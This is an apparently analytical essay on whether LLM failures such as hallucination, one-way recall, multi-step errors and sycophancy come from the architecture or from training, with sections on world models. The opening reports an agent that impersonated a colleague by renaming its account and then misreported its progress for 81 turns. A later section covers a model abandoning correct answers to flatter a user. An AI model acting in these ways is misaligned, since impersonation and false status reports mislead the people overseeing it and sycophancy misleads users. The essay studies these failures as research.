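Transcripts can show whether an agent had a chance to recover and what it did with that chance, while success curves cannot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

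The researchers then examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several language-model agents work together. In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error that led to failure typically appeared about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the transcript, such as a search result or a message from another agent, contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. Some runs included a retry or a new plan, but none of these fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

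These agents were clearly bad at recovering from the errors that made them fail. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, leaving out those in which an agent recovered and succeeded, so the results can't give a recovery rate. Even in some of the failed runs, the agents had repaired earlier mistakes before a different one caused the failure. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of its work. Some failures also came from outside the model. A scan of 58 runs from one system found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

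The findings fit poorly with the idea that risk builds up evenly from token to token. In most of the runs, an early wrong decision or invented fact persisted even though evidence against it was available. Lowering e would help by making the first mistake rarer. Teaching agents to check their beliefs against what they have just read could help even if they made as many mistakes as before.

### Lower risk or better recovery?

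LeCun is right that RLHF leaves generation autoregressive. But an autoregressive model's chance of success falls exponentially only if the risk of an error it never repairs persists as the output gets longer. Feedback training can change how often a model repairs its errors without changing the architecture.

Whether reinforcement learning helps a model recover from mistakes probably depends on the kind of feedback. None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training on recovery, so LeCun's claim that RLHF just reduces e could be correct for models like InstructGPT. The evidence for recovery is stronger with RLVR. R1-Zero began to check and revise its answers during training, though it had probably seen such corrections in pretraining. The Qwen3 results also suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model less vulnerable to its own mistakes, though the models may have ignored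 the faulty record. RLVR probably both lowers e and makes some recovery more reliable, but the failed agent runs show how incomplete that recovery can be.

A better test would use checkpoints of one model from before and after each stage of training. Researchers would plant the same error at a known point in the model's work, leave its reasoning in the context, and measure how often it repairs the error and reaches the right result. They would also measure how often it makes a new error when its previous work is correct. Starting again would have to take much more work than repairing the error, so that the model could not easily succeed by ignoring its earlier work. If training lowered only the rate of new errors, LeCun's account of feedback training would hold up. If the repair rate also rose, and stayed high on tasks much longer than those used in training, the exponential argument would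 fail for that model even though it still wrote one token at a time.

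## Hallucination, one-way recall and multi-step tasks: is the architecture at fault?

Researchers can compare checkpoints of one model to see what each stage of training changes, but not what the architecture contributes, because every checkpoint has the same architecture. To separate the effects of training and architecture, they need one comparison that changes the architecture while keeping the training as similar as they can, and another that changes the training while keeping the architecture the same.

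If the detour view is right, the fault should shrink when the architecture changes and remain after every change of training. If the fault is just as common in a different architecture, the transformer isn't especially to blame. A fault can also shrink when either the architecture or the training changes, because it may depend on a particular combination of the two.

Real comparisons are messier than this. One of the main alternatives is the diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, often beginning with the ones it can predict most confidently. The network is usually still a transformer, but each position can draw on text on both sides. Diffusion models also have a different training objective, predicting randomly hidden words. A difference between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one could therefore come from the objective instead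 of the architecture.

### Why a base model makes things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and argue that pretraining would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true.

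Their argument starts from an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability, and we can count a high enough probability as a verdict of "valid". If the model gets a share m of the test wrong, its error rate when it writes statements of its own is at least

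2m − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is about 0.003. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test statements must therefore write errors at least 19.7% of the time.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rated as valid, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss, so training would likely correct the mismatch.

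Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. To estimate how often a model will get birthdays wrong, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. If a biologist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. It could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to state dates as often as its sources do.

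None of this depends on the transformer or on predicting one token at a time, but a model's architecture can add errors. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" when the choice depends on a pronoun earlier in the sentence, so it gets at least half of these cases wrong however well its developer trains it. A transformer can use the earlier pronoun in its prediction.

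Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be far less useful than a chatbot, so developers have to weigh removing errors against losing good answers.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess is then worth 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess is worth

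0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better by abstaining. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A penalty of three corresponds to a threshold of 75%, though the paper misprints it as two. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, so that developers can't dispute how cautious a model should have been.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

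The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to guess and to abstain, and the KL penalty weight (β) is 0.2. Ideal training on the ordinary score multiplies the odds of guessing by e³, or about 20, which raises the probability of guessing from 50% to 95%. With the three-point penalty, training lowers it from 50% to 5%. The architecture and the model's knowledge are the same in both cases.

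That is a calculation, and Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under the new scoring. They do cite earlier findings that RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback all reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. InstructGPT, which kept GPT-3's architecture, also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that should be answered only from the prompt. But RLVR could easily encourage guessing, because a checker that passes only correct answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

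### Is hallucination structural?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal published in December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer continues patterns in text and contains nothing that registers whether a statement is true. When the training data barely covers a topic, they say, the model fills the gap with whatever fits the pattern. They think a different reward can make this less frequent but can't remove its cause.

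Their evidence comes from a system they call the Licensing Oracle, which checks the model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers. But a perfect outside checker would also block the false answers of a diffusion model, or of a person guessing, so this result doesn't show what caused the language model's false answers or rule out other remedies.

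A transformer can withhold an answer by writing "I don't know", even though it must always produce another token. Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that this requirement makes withholding an answer impossible, but they accept that a model can learn to write the phrase. Their better objection is that the model has no basis for deciding when to write it. Findings cited by Kalai and colleagues count against this, because they show that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answers are accurate. A reward for abstaining could teach the model to use that information.

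The information is imperfect, so some confident errors would remain. Checking answers against an outside source, such as a search engine, could catch some of them, and a developer can attach one to a transformer as easily as to any other architecture. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe hallucination as a property of generative architectures in general, so even if they are right, their argument gives little reason to expect a different kind of text generator to do better.

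### What the impossibility theorems assume

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, offer mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable. Their first theorem uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. Suppose a computer can list every model in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and every question as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Now define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

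As Mohsin and colleagues point out, this holds for any architecture and any training procedure, so it can't help anyone choose between a transformer and a replacement. The proof also defines the correct answers based on the models' answers, whereas a real fact such as Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on DeepSeek-V3's answer. These correct answers are computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right.

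Proving that a model must make one error also doesn't show how often it is wrong on questions people ask. Mohsin and colleagues claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof doesn't work. It chooses which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. A rule that returned to every model infinitely often would repair the proof, but the failures could still be a tiny share of all questions.

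Another of their theorems concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, so any computable model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. A model that can say "I don't know" can avoid these errors by abstaining wherever it has no proof. The theorem therefore rules out any computer program, language model or not, that always answers and is always right.

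Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hallucination". *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain, or even if it gives such a sentence a positive probability, as softmax always does. A proof that hallucination in this sense is unavoidable would be little help in predicting how often a chatbot will mislead its users.

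### Hallucination without left-to-right writing

Guo and Tan (2026) made the other comparison in *Lost in Diffusion*, varying how the model generates text. They paired LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, with Llama 3, an autoregressive model with a similar network. They also paired Dream, another diffusion model, with Qwen2.5, because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. All four were base models, so differences in post-training couldn't affect the results.

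| Measure | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted factual answers that were wrong | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| All factual questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Questions about invented things treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models hallucinated more in both pairs. They also did slightly worse overall on long answers, although LLaDA included more of the relevant facts than Llama 3 did.

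Part of the explanation is that these diffusion models don't revise a word once they have filled it in. An early mistake stays, and the model has to fit the remaining words around it, much as an autoregressive model has to continue from its own mistake. Some failures were new, such as when the model filled in a number or a programming keyword near the end of its answer and then drifted into a mathematics lesson so that the text leading up to it made sense. In a sample of about 100 broken answers per model, this kind of intrusion appeared in 58% of Dream's and 38% of LLaDA's.

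Giving Dream more steps to fill in the blanks improved its long answers, but LLaDA's stayed about the same. Guo and Tan attribute LLaDA's lack of improvement to its tendency to fill in text mostly from left to right anyway. Newer diffusion models can edit words they have already written and might do better.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Converting Qwen2.5 into Dream changed its weights and perhaps some of its knowledge, and the researchers had both diffusion models fill blocks of 1,024 tokens, longer than they were trained to handle. Diffusion training is also less mature. The results therefore don't show that diffusion models must hallucinate more, but they are evidence against left-to-right generation being the main cause of hallucination. Together with InstructGPT's improvement, they are close to the opposite of what the detour view predicts.

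### Knowing a fact in one direction

The reversal curse is better evidence for the detour view. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require going from B to A. For example, a model might learn that Alice's child is Bob and still be unable to name Bob's parent. Strong models can usually work out the reverse if the statement is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

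Next-token training makes this failure likely. Training on "Alice's child is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice", but nothing in the sentence makes "Alice" more probable after "Bob". In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this for a very simple autoregressive model that reads only two-token sequences. As training continues, the probability of the second token given the first approaches 1, while the probability of the first given the second stays at chance.

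A diffusion model also trains on sentences such as "[blank]'s child is Bob", where it has to predict "Alice" from "Bob". Jeon and colleagues point out that this practice needn't help with the reverse question, "Bob's parent is [blank]", where the blank comes after the name instead of before it.

They explain the transfer with a network that has a single attention layer. In that network, the support that "Bob" gives to "Alice" as the missing word is a product:

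α × Y

Here Y is the strength of the stored link from Bob to Alice, and α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to "Bob". In most current models, word order affects α but not Y. Suppose training raises Y to 5, and 60% of the blank's attention goes to "Bob" in the trained arrangement and 40% in the reverse one. "Alice" then gets a boost of 3 in the trained arrangement and 2 in the reverse, even though the reverse never appeared in training. Left-to-right training on the same sentence instead strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, which is a separate number in the network.

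Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion and autoregressive models on pairs of letters in a fixed order. Both learned the trained direction almost perfectly. In the reverse direction, the diffusion model scored between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, and the autoregressive model scored 0%.

They then changed only the way the diffusion model represented word order. With sequences of ten tokens, a method that mixes position into each word's stored content scored 12% when tested in reverse. The method that most current models use, which affects only attention, scored 43%. A third method, which just adjusts attention according to the distance between words, scored nearly 100%. The data, model size and training procedure stayed the same, so the comparison shows unusually clearly that a detail of architecture can determine whether a model can recall a fact in both directions.

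### Reverse questions in larger models

The pattern held when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned full-sized models on facts stated in one direction. On T-REx, a set of general facts, LLaDA scored 92% in the trained direction and 82% in reverse, and Dream scored 83% and 35%. Three autoregressive models scored 87% to 100% in the trained direction but no more than 3% in reverse. Across all datasets, their reverse scores ranged from 0% to about 16%.

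The autoregressive models had already gone through post-training, but they still showed the reversal curse when they learned new facts. One of them, Qwen3.5, was built for reasoning, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left it no room to reason. With more space, it might have gone through the parents it knew until it found one whose child was Bob.

Diffusion doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on about 1,500 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer questions in the same direction. It answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" correctly, but only 47% of questions like "Who is B's child?" and 25% of questions like "Whose parent is B?".

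LLaDA also got only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same parent in different words, so some of its errors have nothing to do with direction. According to He and colleagues, the causes are a lack of examples connecting "parent" with "child", the one-way data, and a tendency to get only part of a name right, which accounted for about 27% of the errors they examined.

As a remedy, they hid whole names during training and added a few hundred examples that state facts in reverse or spell out how the two relations are connected. They describe it as effective, but it raised the scores of the model trained on "A's parent is whom?" by only 1 to 4 points on the three unfamiliar questions.

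An autoregressive model can learn a fact in both directions if its training data states both, and several groups have reduced the reversal curse by adding reversed text. This solution is clumsy because someone has to supply the reversals, and He and colleagues say it generalises poorly to new relations. Changing either the architecture or the data reduces one-way recall, which most likely comes from left-to-right training combined with text that usually states a fact in only one direction. One-way recall fits the detour view better than hallucination does, but a missing reverse link is a fairly narrow obstacle to general intelligence, especially for a model that can search its memory or the web.

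### Too many steps for one pass

Some questions require chaining facts. To name Alice's maternal grandmother, a model has to find Alice's mother and then that woman's mother. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably for a large enough family tree. The layer has to gather what it needs about the second link before it has worked out the first, and it can pass along only a limited amount of information. That amount rises with the number of attention heads, the size of the layer and the precision of its numbers.

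Real transformers have dozens of layers, so they can follow more than one link in a single pass. But the number of layers is fixed, and the chain might have more links than one pass can follow. Peng and colleagues' results for deeper networks rely on assumptions about computational complexity that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

Dziri and colleagues had found a similar weakness in 2023. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 problems such as long multiplication and logic puzzles, and accuracy dropped sharply as the problems grew. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, it did well on problems of the sizes used in training but badly on larger ones. They concluded that the models were often matching pieces of calculations from their training data rather than applying a general method.

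Writing out the steps gets around the limit of a single pass. Once the model has written "Alice's mother is Beth", the next pass can start from Beth, so the number of steps depends on how much the model writes, not on how many layers it has. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a transformer working this way can in principle solve any computationally tractable problem. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right procedure, or that the model will carry it out without mistakes.

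Kalai and colleagues give a small example in which training made the difference. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", so it can't simply read off the letters, and this helped cause the error. Even though R1 is built on the same base model, it reliably counts one D because it spells the word out.

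Writing out steps changes which problems a language model can solve, but many critics aren't impressed. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* quotes Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who calls the steps a "trick" and still "just next-token prediction", which may be true. The article covers a February 2026 survey that links reasoning failures to the transformer. Peiyang Song, a co-author of the survey, says scaling alone probably won't fix them all and the answer may involve new architectures or better robustness training. The survey looked only at transformers, so we can't conclude from it whether a different network would fail less.

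### Apple's puzzles

In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and as the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. Many commentators took this as proof that language models can't really reason.

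Critics replied that some of the puzzles required more text than the models could write. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens a move, that comes to about 330,000 tokens, five times the maximum answer length in R1-Zero's training. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. Models could also write a short program that printed the moves for a tower they couldn't complete by listing the moves themselves.

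These objections don't explain every failure, since models also failed on short river-crossing puzzles that had solutions. But the study varied puzzle size and tested only transformers, so it provides little evidence on whether another architecture would do better. It did compare some models with and without training in long reasoning, and the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles.

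### Models with a fixed memory

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a different kind of network from transformers. A transformer keeps the whole text available as it runs, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A state-space model compresses the text into a memory of fixed size. It therefore needs less computation on long texts, but Malach and colleagues prove that it has a limit of its own.

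The proof compares the number of possible memory states with the number of possible answers. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in about 10³⁰¹ different states. Two 400-digit numbers can add up to more than 10³⁹⁹ different totals, so after reading the problem, the memory can't distinguish most of the possible answers. Writing out steps doesn't help, because the model has to pass those steps through the same memory. Real models have far more than 1,000 bits of memory, but any fixed-size memory is too small for some sums.

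Malach and colleagues got around this too, by letting the model use an outside memory any number of times, reading a digit, writing a result and moving on. A Mamba model trained to add numbers of up to five digits could then add numbers of 1,000 digits. In a simple coding task, Mamba learned from examples with up to 16 files and still worked on larger collections. On those, it did better than Pythia, a transformer, when both could interact with the code repeatedly. Pythia did better on small collections and when each model could use a tool only once.

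The training examples laid out the right procedure for each task, which developers can't do for every problem, and results on the Tower of Hanoi were more modest. Still, the study shows that it is hard to blame an architecture alone. The state-space model is more limited in theory than a transformer that writes out its steps, yet with suitable tools and training it handled some longer problems better.

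### Sycophancy in a hybrid model

Very little research compares sycophancy across architectures. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four reasoning models, including Falcon-H1R, which combines transformer and Mamba components. After checking that each model could usually answer a set of science questions, he had a simulated user talk about the subject, often with a personal story, and suggest a wrong answer. In one conversation, the user said their grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami. The model switched from the correct answer to the user's suggestion, "tidal waves and sedimentation", as soon as its reasoning mentioned the village.

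Duszenko looked for sentences like that one, after which the model was much less likely to reach the correct answer. A simple classifier used Falcon's internal numbers to tell these sentences from ones that committed Falcon to the correct answer. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the three transformers, the figure was between 74% and 85%.

So a partly different architecture doesn't prevent sycophancy. These percentages measure how easily sycophancy can be detected, though, not how often each model gave in. Falcon also still contains attention layers, and it learned through reinforcement learning, while the other three learned by imitating R1. These limits make the comparison a weak test, though its result fits the evidence that sycophancy comes mainly from rewards and training examples.

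The table sets out the most likely source of each fault and the effect of feedback training.

| Fault | Likely source | Did feedback training reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Pretraining on facts that follow no pattern, then grading that rewards guesses | Partly. InstructGPT invented things about half as often as GPT-3, but right-or-wrong rewards can encourage guessing |
| One-way recall | Left-to-right training on text that states facts in one direction, with some effect from how the network represents word order | No sign of it. Post-trained autoregressive models scored 0% to 16% on reverse questions with short answers |
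| Failure on multi-step tasks | A fixed number of layers per pass, and too little training in writing out steps | Yes, on some tasks. R1 counts letters and adds long lists that V3 gets wrong |
| Sycophancy | Rewards and training examples that favour agreement | It depends on the reward. Preference training has both raised and lowered it |

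## Must general intelligence learn from experience and the physical world?

One version of the detour view holds that a chatbot that never invented a fact or flattered a user could still be a dead end, because it has no experience of the physical world and stops learning when its training ends. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton (a pioneer of reinforcement learning) and François Chollet (who co-founded the ARC Prize to measure progress towards AGI) each argue along these lines. They disagree about what language models lack, and more feedback training could supply some of it.

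### What text leaves out

LeCun argues that people learn much of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting, and never write most of it down. He also argues that a generally intelligent system needs this knowledge but can't acquire it by predicting every detail of what it will see, and must instead predict something more abstract.

In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He accepts that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable than events in the world.

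LeCun also claims that watching the world teaches a small child more about it than all the writing on the internet can teach the largest language model, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A rough estimate shows how much such a comparison depends on its assumptions. A child awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four. Assuming the eyes transmit 2 megabytes a second, that is about 115 terabytes. Lambert's range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens for pretraining is 20 to 200 terabytes, at four bytes a token. The child could therefore have received anywhere from about half as much data as the model to almost six times as much.

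Bytes are a poor measure because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. Children born blind receive far less visual data and still grow up intelligent.

### Predicting a summary of the future

A language model can express uncertainty about the next token by giving each token in a fixed list a probability, such as 60% for one and 40% for another. Listing every possible video frame is impractical, because even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels can take more than 10^470,000 forms. If a car approaching a junction might turn either way, a model trained to predict a single image with the smallest average error will draw a faint car on both roads. Newer video generators avoid this blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to generate every visible detail, including each leaf on the trees.

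In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a representation of the next image, which is a list of numbers that summarises it, rather than the image itself. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes one of the simplest versions.

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into 192 numbers.
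2. A predictor takes those numbers and an action, such as moving a robot arm to the left, and computes the numbers it expects for the next image.
3. The encoder processes the image that actually came next, and training reduces the squared distance between the expected and actual numbers.

The encoder could cheat by giving every image the same numbers. Every prediction would then be correct, and the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this failure, known as collapse, Maes and colleagues add a second term:

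loss = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖² + λ × (departure from a bell curve)

The second term keeps the representations from all being the same by growing when they don't spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The constant λ, normally 0.1, sets the term's weight.

If a leaf's movement is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce prediction error by leaving the leaf out. But the car's turn is unpredictable too, and a pedestrian needs to know about it. A predictor that gives a single answer could blur the two turns together in its representation, as the other model did in its image. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes an extra input that lets a JEPA represent several possible futures. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one probabilistic version has so far worked only in theory and toy experiments.

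To make a robot act, the user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder also turns into numbers. Nobody has to supply a reward or judge an answer. Software proposes many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates where each would lead. The software keeps the sequences predicted to end closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

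LeWorldModel has more in common with a language model than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the predictor is autoregressive, using each prediction as the input to the next. Maes and colleagues warn that errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead, which is close to LeCun's complaint about language models. They limit these errors by having the system check a new image before it has carried out too much of the plan.

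### A million hours of video and a cup

The best-known test with real robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm.

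They tested the result on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded movements. Each figure below averages ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
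| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are large differences, even with only 20 attempts per figure. But for the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning each action took 16 seconds, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed nearly five minutes of planning. Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video, took four minutes per action and did worse at handling objects. This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, but it provides little evidence about language models.

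V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child can do far more with a cup. This suggests that hours of watching are probably not the main thing missing from AI. Perhaps children learn more from each hour because they choose what to push, drop and look at.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival that uses a large pretrained encoder, and did better at pushing a block and moving a jointed arm to a target. DINO-WM did slightly better with a cube in three dimensions, and both main rivals did better at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour, which suggests it had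 learned something about how objects move. All these tests were in simulation and involved only short plans. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier planning results with JEPA as "promising yet still limited".

The latest result concerns questions about what would have happened if a different action had been taken. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preprint from November by LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku, in which an unknown current pushes a boat off course. Suppose the boat heads 10 km north and ends up 2 km too far east. The gap between the prediction and the outcome reveals the current, so if the boat had headed 10 km east instead, it would have ended up about 12 km east. The researchers prove that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. In four physics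 simulators, adding the observed outcome raised R², the share of the variation that the model predicts, from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method needs no retraining, but it works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, which are systems that predict the consequences of actions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but still had no product and only about a dozen staff in early June. In a later report, Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relaying TechCrunch, co-founder Michael Rabbat confirmed that the company was still researching and building and had no product plans or timetable. The robot and LeWorldModel results show what the approach can do, but they came from Meta, universities and a Samsung laboratory,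 not AMI Labs. They also test only part of LeCun's design. The version in his talk slides, LeCun (2023), also includes planning at several levels of detail and a module that configures the others for each task.

### Language models that see and move

Developers can also give a language model images, video and control of a robot. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model and tested the combination on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. It scored 84.0, a record for systems with about 8 billion weights. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes two robot models that combine the approaches more closely. VLA-JEPA learns to predict future representations during pretraining, while JEPA-VLA feeds representations from a frozen video model into an existing robot model that handles vision and language.

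A model that predicts representations can also generate images. PAN 2, an open world model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the video lets people check the model's predictions against what happens. If hybrids like these turn out best, language models won't have been the dead end LeCun called them, though he will have been right about what they lacked.

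His second premise also depends on what AGI has to do. If it has to be competent at any cognitive desk job, the question is how much of that work requires physical understanding that text and pictures don't provide. An accountant rarely needs to predict how a cup will slide across a table, but an engineer looking at a photograph of a cracked beam needs to predict what will happen under load.

### Does a language model have a goal?

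In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that the problem with language models starts with imitation, because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the model has nothing to learn from once people are using it.

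Patel replied that reinforcement learning supplies the goal, since a language model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad presumably had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the empirical world responds. This is a large concession, because RLVR is feedback training. His remaining objection is to the range of goals that developers can set.

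He also denies that imitation gives a model useful prior knowledge. He argues that a prior is a first guess at the truth, and language models have no truth to check it against. R1-Zero's results make his view hard to accept. The model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems when its reinforcement learning began, and those correct answers gave the algorithm something to reinforce. A network with random weights would have written gibberish and earned almost no reward.

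Patel also replied that a model working on a maths problem often notices its method is failing and starts again. Sutton answered that language models aren't surprised by events and don't change in response. Their weights don't change during a conversation, but each new token in the context changes the probabilities of later ones, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as change.

### Learning from consequences

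*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, is more favorable to language models. The title of The Decoder's article, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, sums up the essay's main proposal. Agents would learn over long periods instead of in short conversations, and get their rewards from what happens in their environment. Physics World quotes Silver telling an audience in Heidelberg that supplying AI with existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question", which is how AI can learn for itself.

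Silver and Sutton want to replace "human prejudgement", in which people rate an output without seeing its consequences. A labeller can tell whether a cake recipe looks good by reading it, but has to bake the cake to find out how it tastes. RLHF usually relies on judgements made without trying the result. Human feedback from someone who has baked the cake avoids their objection because it is based on a consequence.

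*The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of the essay, quotes its complaint that RLHF sidestepped value functions by relying on human experts. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. InstructGPT trained a network to estimate future reward, but the reward was a score for how the answer looked, so the network could not learn the results of following the answer, such as how a cake turned out.

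None of this is an argument against feedback training. The essay quotes DeepSeek's statement that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Silver and Sutton expect reinforcement learning to play a much larger part than it does in current reasoning models. That is compatible with the weak path view as long as the system that learns is still a language model. In the interview with Patel, however, Sutton said that a system without a goal was starting in the wrong place.

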